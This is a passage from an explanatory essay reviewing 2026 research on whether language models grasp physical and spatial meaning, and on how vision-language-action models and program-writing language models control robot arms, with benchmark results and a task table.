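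Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar problem in 21 newer models. They asked each model to list four things that came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", as people had done in an earlier study. The models listed more words that merely go with the noun, and fewer feelings and inner states, than people did. No model's answers correlated with people's by more than 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer. But when the researchers asked directly how strongly a word relates to touch, emotion and so on, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level.

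The researchers also looked inside two small models and found patterns of activity associated with bodily or social meanings. When they strengthened these patterns, the models listed more properties of that kind. The models contained the knowledge but did not use it as people do.

A model may therefore score poorly on the senses because the text lacks the information, because the model did not learn it from the text, or because the model learned it but does not use it in its answers. These two studies suggest that the text contains much of the information Xu and colleagues found missing from models. But the studies tested only broad facts, such as whether people use their hands for something, and not details such as how hard to squeeze a particular wet mug, which hardly anyone writes down.

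### Putting shapes beside words

In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) think the problem is how models store spatial information. A language model processes a scene as a string of words and has no place to store an object's exact position and outline. They added such a place to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, increasing its number of weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) by 4.4 per cent.

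In their system, each object is a token that sits in the same sequence as the words. It consists of 37 numbers. Five of them give the object's position, angle and size on a flat surface, and the other 32 encode its outline. When the model reads "move the triangle 0.8 to the right", it outputs a change to these numbers, and a separate memory stores the result:

new position = old position + change

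Suppose the triangle starts at −0.6 and a cup is at 0.2. The model could work out that the triangle ends up at the cup by adding −0.6 and 0.8, without using the shapes. A marker that the model produces before answering prevents this by hiding all the earlier text, leaving only the question and the objects.

The model answered 71 per cent of 300 test problems correctly. When the researchers replaced the objects' numbers with zeros before it answered, it got 38 per cent right. It was nearly perfect at naming shapes and judging relative positions, but answered only 55 per cent of questions about gaps and contact correctly. It was therefore much better at judging the relations that prepositions express than at judging the exact fit between two edges, which matters more in grasping.

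The model also produced fairly accurate outlines of things it had not been trained to draw, such as an umbrella and a croissant. The researchers had trained it on 2,840 other nouns, each matched to one of about 50 basic shapes. For 32 new nouns with similar shapes, it chose the right basic shape 74 per cent of the time. The model seems to have learned something about what these things look like from ordinary text, and the training seems to have helped it use that knowledge to draw. It could not draw a heart or a spoon well, because none of the basic shapes was close enough.

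In another test, the scenes were described only in English sentences such as "the phone is below the umbrella", with no coordinates. The model arranged the objects correctly in nearly all of 200 problems and answered every yes-or-no question about relations the text had not mentioned. The new tokens gave the model a better way to keep the information in the sentences but added nothing to it.

The results show that the altered model relies on the shapes, but they don't show that it needs them. Magnan and Kozlowski don't report how the original model performs on the same problems. The scenes are flat and artificial, with at most five objects. The altered model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary English.

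### A puzzle about tests in words

In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott raises a problem for any attempt to find the limits of language by questioning a text-only model. The test requires the researcher to put both the question and the correct answer into words, and a model could in principle learn from text to give any answer that can be put into words. So such a test could never reveal knowledge that words can't express.

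Trott had expected language models to need experience of the world to handle sentences such as "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." He assumed that people draw on their experience of rocks and vases to work out that "it" is the vase. Yet some models trained only on text respond to such sentences much as people do. They may have learned how rocks and vases behave, or they may have found a shortcut in the way people use the words. In an extreme case, a system could look up each answer in an enormous table. Trott still recommends varying the questions to catch shortcuts, but he doubts that this could rule them out in principle. Collins's imitation games can't rule them out either.

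The puzzle protects models less than it might seem to, because a model can learn from text only what people have written. Which way a catcher's gaze moves as the ball approaches is an easy question to ask in words, and the correct answer is "up". But most of the ball players whom Reed and his co-authors questioned got this wrong, so a model that learned from players' own accounts would probably get it wrong too. A test in words can therefore reveal what is missing from existing text, even if it can't show what no text could contain.

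Trott considers it absurd to test a text-based model by asking it to pick up a cup of coffee. But engineers can connect a model to a robot arm, and anyone can see whether it picks up the cup.

### From an instruction to a movement

One way to make the connection is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and verbal instructions and outputs robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind made by the company Physical Intelligence. It works roughly like this:

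1. A person gives an instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen".
2. A planning model turns it into the next small step, such as "open the fridge door".
3. An image-generating model draws what the robot's cameras should see once the step is done.
4. The main network receives the step in words, the drawn images, recent camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints.
5. A smaller network attached to it, called the action expert, produces a short series of commands for the joints or the gripper.
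6. The robot carries out some of these commands, and the process repeats with new camera images.

In short:

movements = f(instruction, goal images, camera images, joint angles)

Here *f* is the trained network. Apart from the instruction and a few labels, its inputs and outputs are all continuous quantities (brightness, angles and positions). But the division between words and movements is not absolute, because during training the main network also learns to predict movements that the engineers have converted into tokens, much as a language model predicts words.

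The company's earlier models worked from a short instruction, without goal images. Ai and colleagues added the images because "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. They also note that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to express in words. Both are practical examples of premise 2, that spatial words are too coarse, and the engineers worked around the problem by adding pictures.

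Even so, the earlier models could open things when given a few words of instruction, because they had learned the details of the grasp in training. Similarly, "pick it up by the handle" is enough instruction for someone who has been picking things up for years.

A person can also coach π0.7 one step at a time through an unfamiliar task, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. Engineers can then use the coaching to train the planning model, so that the robot does the whole task by itself. As with a human pupil, the coach uses words to combine movements that the robot can already make.

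### Demonstrations, simulation and touch

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. No similar record of joint angles existed, so robot companies have to make their own. Usually a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and movements. For *TAO-DA* (2026), a model for two-armed robots, the researchers recorded 9,080 such demonstrations. Training then adjusts the network until the recorded movements become likely, given the camera images and the instruction.

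π0.7 also learns from failed attempts and from videos of people. If the engineers simply mixed these with good demonstrations, the model would tend to average them and perform badly. They therefore label each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and ask for a fast, high-quality performance when the robot is working.

Some of this knowledge carries over from one body to another. Ai and colleagues report that the model π0.7 folded a T-shirt using a robot for which it had no laundry training. It did as well as expert operators who were steering that robot through the task for the first time. A human teacher can't pass on the muscle signals that suit her own arm, but a model trained on several robots seems to learn something about folding that doesn't depend on any one of them.

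Simulation lets a robot practise thousands of times without breaking anything. But Lorica (2026) explains in *I changed my mind about world models* that small errors in the simulated friction, weight or stiffness can make a movement fail in reality. He describes an experiment by Ken Goldberg's group in which an AI model watched a brief clip of a robot using a sponge to clean ink from a metal bar. The model built a simulation from the video, and AI agents used it to improve the robot's program. In one real trial the robot pushed the bar over, because nobody can reliably tell from a video how heavy a bar is.

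The data did not include the weight of that particular bar, so more text about metal bars or a sharper video would not have helped. People have the same problem with an empty milk carton they think is full, and they solve it by lifting the carton and adjusting their force. The robot needed to push the bar gently and sense how it moved.

Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gives a similar reason why robots learned backflips before scrambling eggs. Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that Rao thinks a backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, whereas cooking eggs requires it to understand the world. Gemini Robotics 2, which the company showed in July 2026, can change lightbulbs and tie knots.

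Touch matters most when something starts to slip. According to a trade column, DoNews' *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), a robot hand typically needs to correct its force 20 to 100 times a second to keep hold of a slipping object, while a large language model directing a robot typically updates its plan only once or twice a second. In a test on a real robot arm playing a board game, pieces fell or ended up out of place 14 times. The column attributes this to the slow updates, though misjudging a piece's position could have the same result.

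Johansson and Westling's volunteers also corrected slips too quickly for deliberate thought. A robot that takes instructions from a language model similarly needs a separate controller to handle the grip.

### What robots could do in autumn 2026

Robots are now fairly reliable at simple tasks with one arm. *TAO-DA* succeeded in 88 per cent of real one-arm trials after training on its demonstrations, and two rival models trained on the same data succeeded in 80 to 82 per cent. Robot hands with fingers are less reliable. In *GALA* (2026), the best model succeeded 80 per cent of the time at picking up and placing an object, but only 62 per cent at flipping a cup, which requires more control of contact.

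Using two hands together is harder still. *Beyond Actions* (2026) gives results on DexJoCo, a set of dexterity tasks. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts at the one-armed tasks and 10 per cent at the two-armed ones. A new model raised the overall rate from 39 to 51 per cent, but it unlocked a tablet computer in only 7 per cent of attempts.

Progress has been very fast since the summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) takes the best system on each of five sets of tasks and tracks the share of tasks it completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent by November. General-purpose language models now take the first two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. On RoboDojo, a simulated test with two robot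 arms, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 64.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, according to DoNews. But robots are still slow, and Playground counts most tasks on real robots as unsolved.

### Written programs that pick things up

Language models control robots mainly by writing programs. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm with a simple gripper, or to two arms for folding towels. The model had no training for the tasks or the robot. It could request images from a camera above the table and another on the wrist, which also measured distances. It then wrote code to locate objects and sent commands such as a position and angle for the gripper. Ordinary control software turned each command into joint movements. After each action, the model could look at the result and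 change its plan.

The researchers left out simple tasks, such as putting an object in a bowl, because they were too easy for the model. The table shows the model's results on harder tasks, with average times for successful attempts. The last two columns are for a version that carries out several steps before consulting the model again.

| Task | Successes | Minutes | Successes, faster version | Minutes, faster version |
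|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 | 5 of 5 | 8 |
| Building a pyramid from a picture | 10 of 10 | 22 | 5 of 5 | 10 |
| Building two towers from a picture | 10 of 10 | 21 | 5 of 5 | 7 |
| Building a six-block tower from a picture | 9 of 10 | 28 | not tested | not tested |
| Turning six dice to show a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 | 5 of 5 | 17 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
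| Folding a towel, one end at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Folding a towel, both ends at once | 3 of 5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |

These results show that two of the claims about what AI can't do are out of date. Martial Hebert's remark that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug is still true of a chatbot by itself, because it has no arm. But a general-purpose model given an arm and two cameras can pick up many small objects.

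Li wrote in her November 2025 essay that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, rarely did better than chance when judging distance, orientation or size. A model guessing at orientation would not have turned all six dice to the right number in all ten trials. The trials are weaker evidence about distance, because the wrist camera measured it and the model didn't have to judge it by eye.

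GPT-6 Astra was also slow and expensive. Turning the dice cost an average of $21 in computing. In one 48-minute attempt at fitting the parts together, the model spent 68 per cent of the time reasoning, and the arm moved for only 24 per cent. During that attempt, a tube fell over when the gripper let go. The model looked at the images, picked the tube up again at a tilt of 15 degrees, lowered it upright and checked that it stayed standing.

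In these trials, the words and numbers sent to the arm were enough to produce a grasp, as long as images and measurements kept coming back. The instructions didn't have to describe every joint movement, because the control software, which engineers had also written as text, worked those out.

Jia and colleagues also tested what happens when the model can't intervene during the task. Using a rival method called ASPIRE, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program in advance and improved it in simulation and on the real robot, but could not change it after that. The program built the pyramid in all 25 simulated trials but in only one of ten on the real robot. It could use the cameras, but the model couldn't revise it when a block ended up somewhere unexpected.

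Fixed programs can do much better than that. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), another team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The programs then ran without the model and succeeded 92 per cent of the time. The two teams used different tasks, so their results don't show which method is better. But the second result shows that a written program can contain a working skill if the robot has sensors for it to use.

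Such programs often rely on skills that nobody wrote out by hand. In *GaP* (2026), AI agents assemble a program from 51 ready-made parts, some of which are neural networks that recognise objects or suggest where to grip them. The program calls these parts by name, much as one person might say "grasp" to another. In *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026), the agent tries to flip 24 objects in a simulator and rewrites its program after seeing what went wrong. The neural network doesn't change during practice, so everything the agent learns is in the code.

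This lets researchers test directly whether one performer's written account can help another. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which a model practises each task five times on a simulated humanoid, then faces ten new scenes with only the notes and code it has written. Jia and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra's notes to GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model. Astra had fitted two pairs of parts together five times and recorded which grasps worked, what it had corrected and the programs it had used. Terra succeeded more often with these notes than without them, and its successful attempts took about a third less time.

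Premise 4 is that a description leaves out what doing requires. Terra's improvement came entirely from a description, though it still had to look at the parts and work out where they were. It also had an advantage that human pupils never have, because it used the same arm as Astra, the model that wrote the notes. A grip setting that worked for Astra would work for Terra, whereas a pupil who copied her teacher's exact movements would do so with a different hand.
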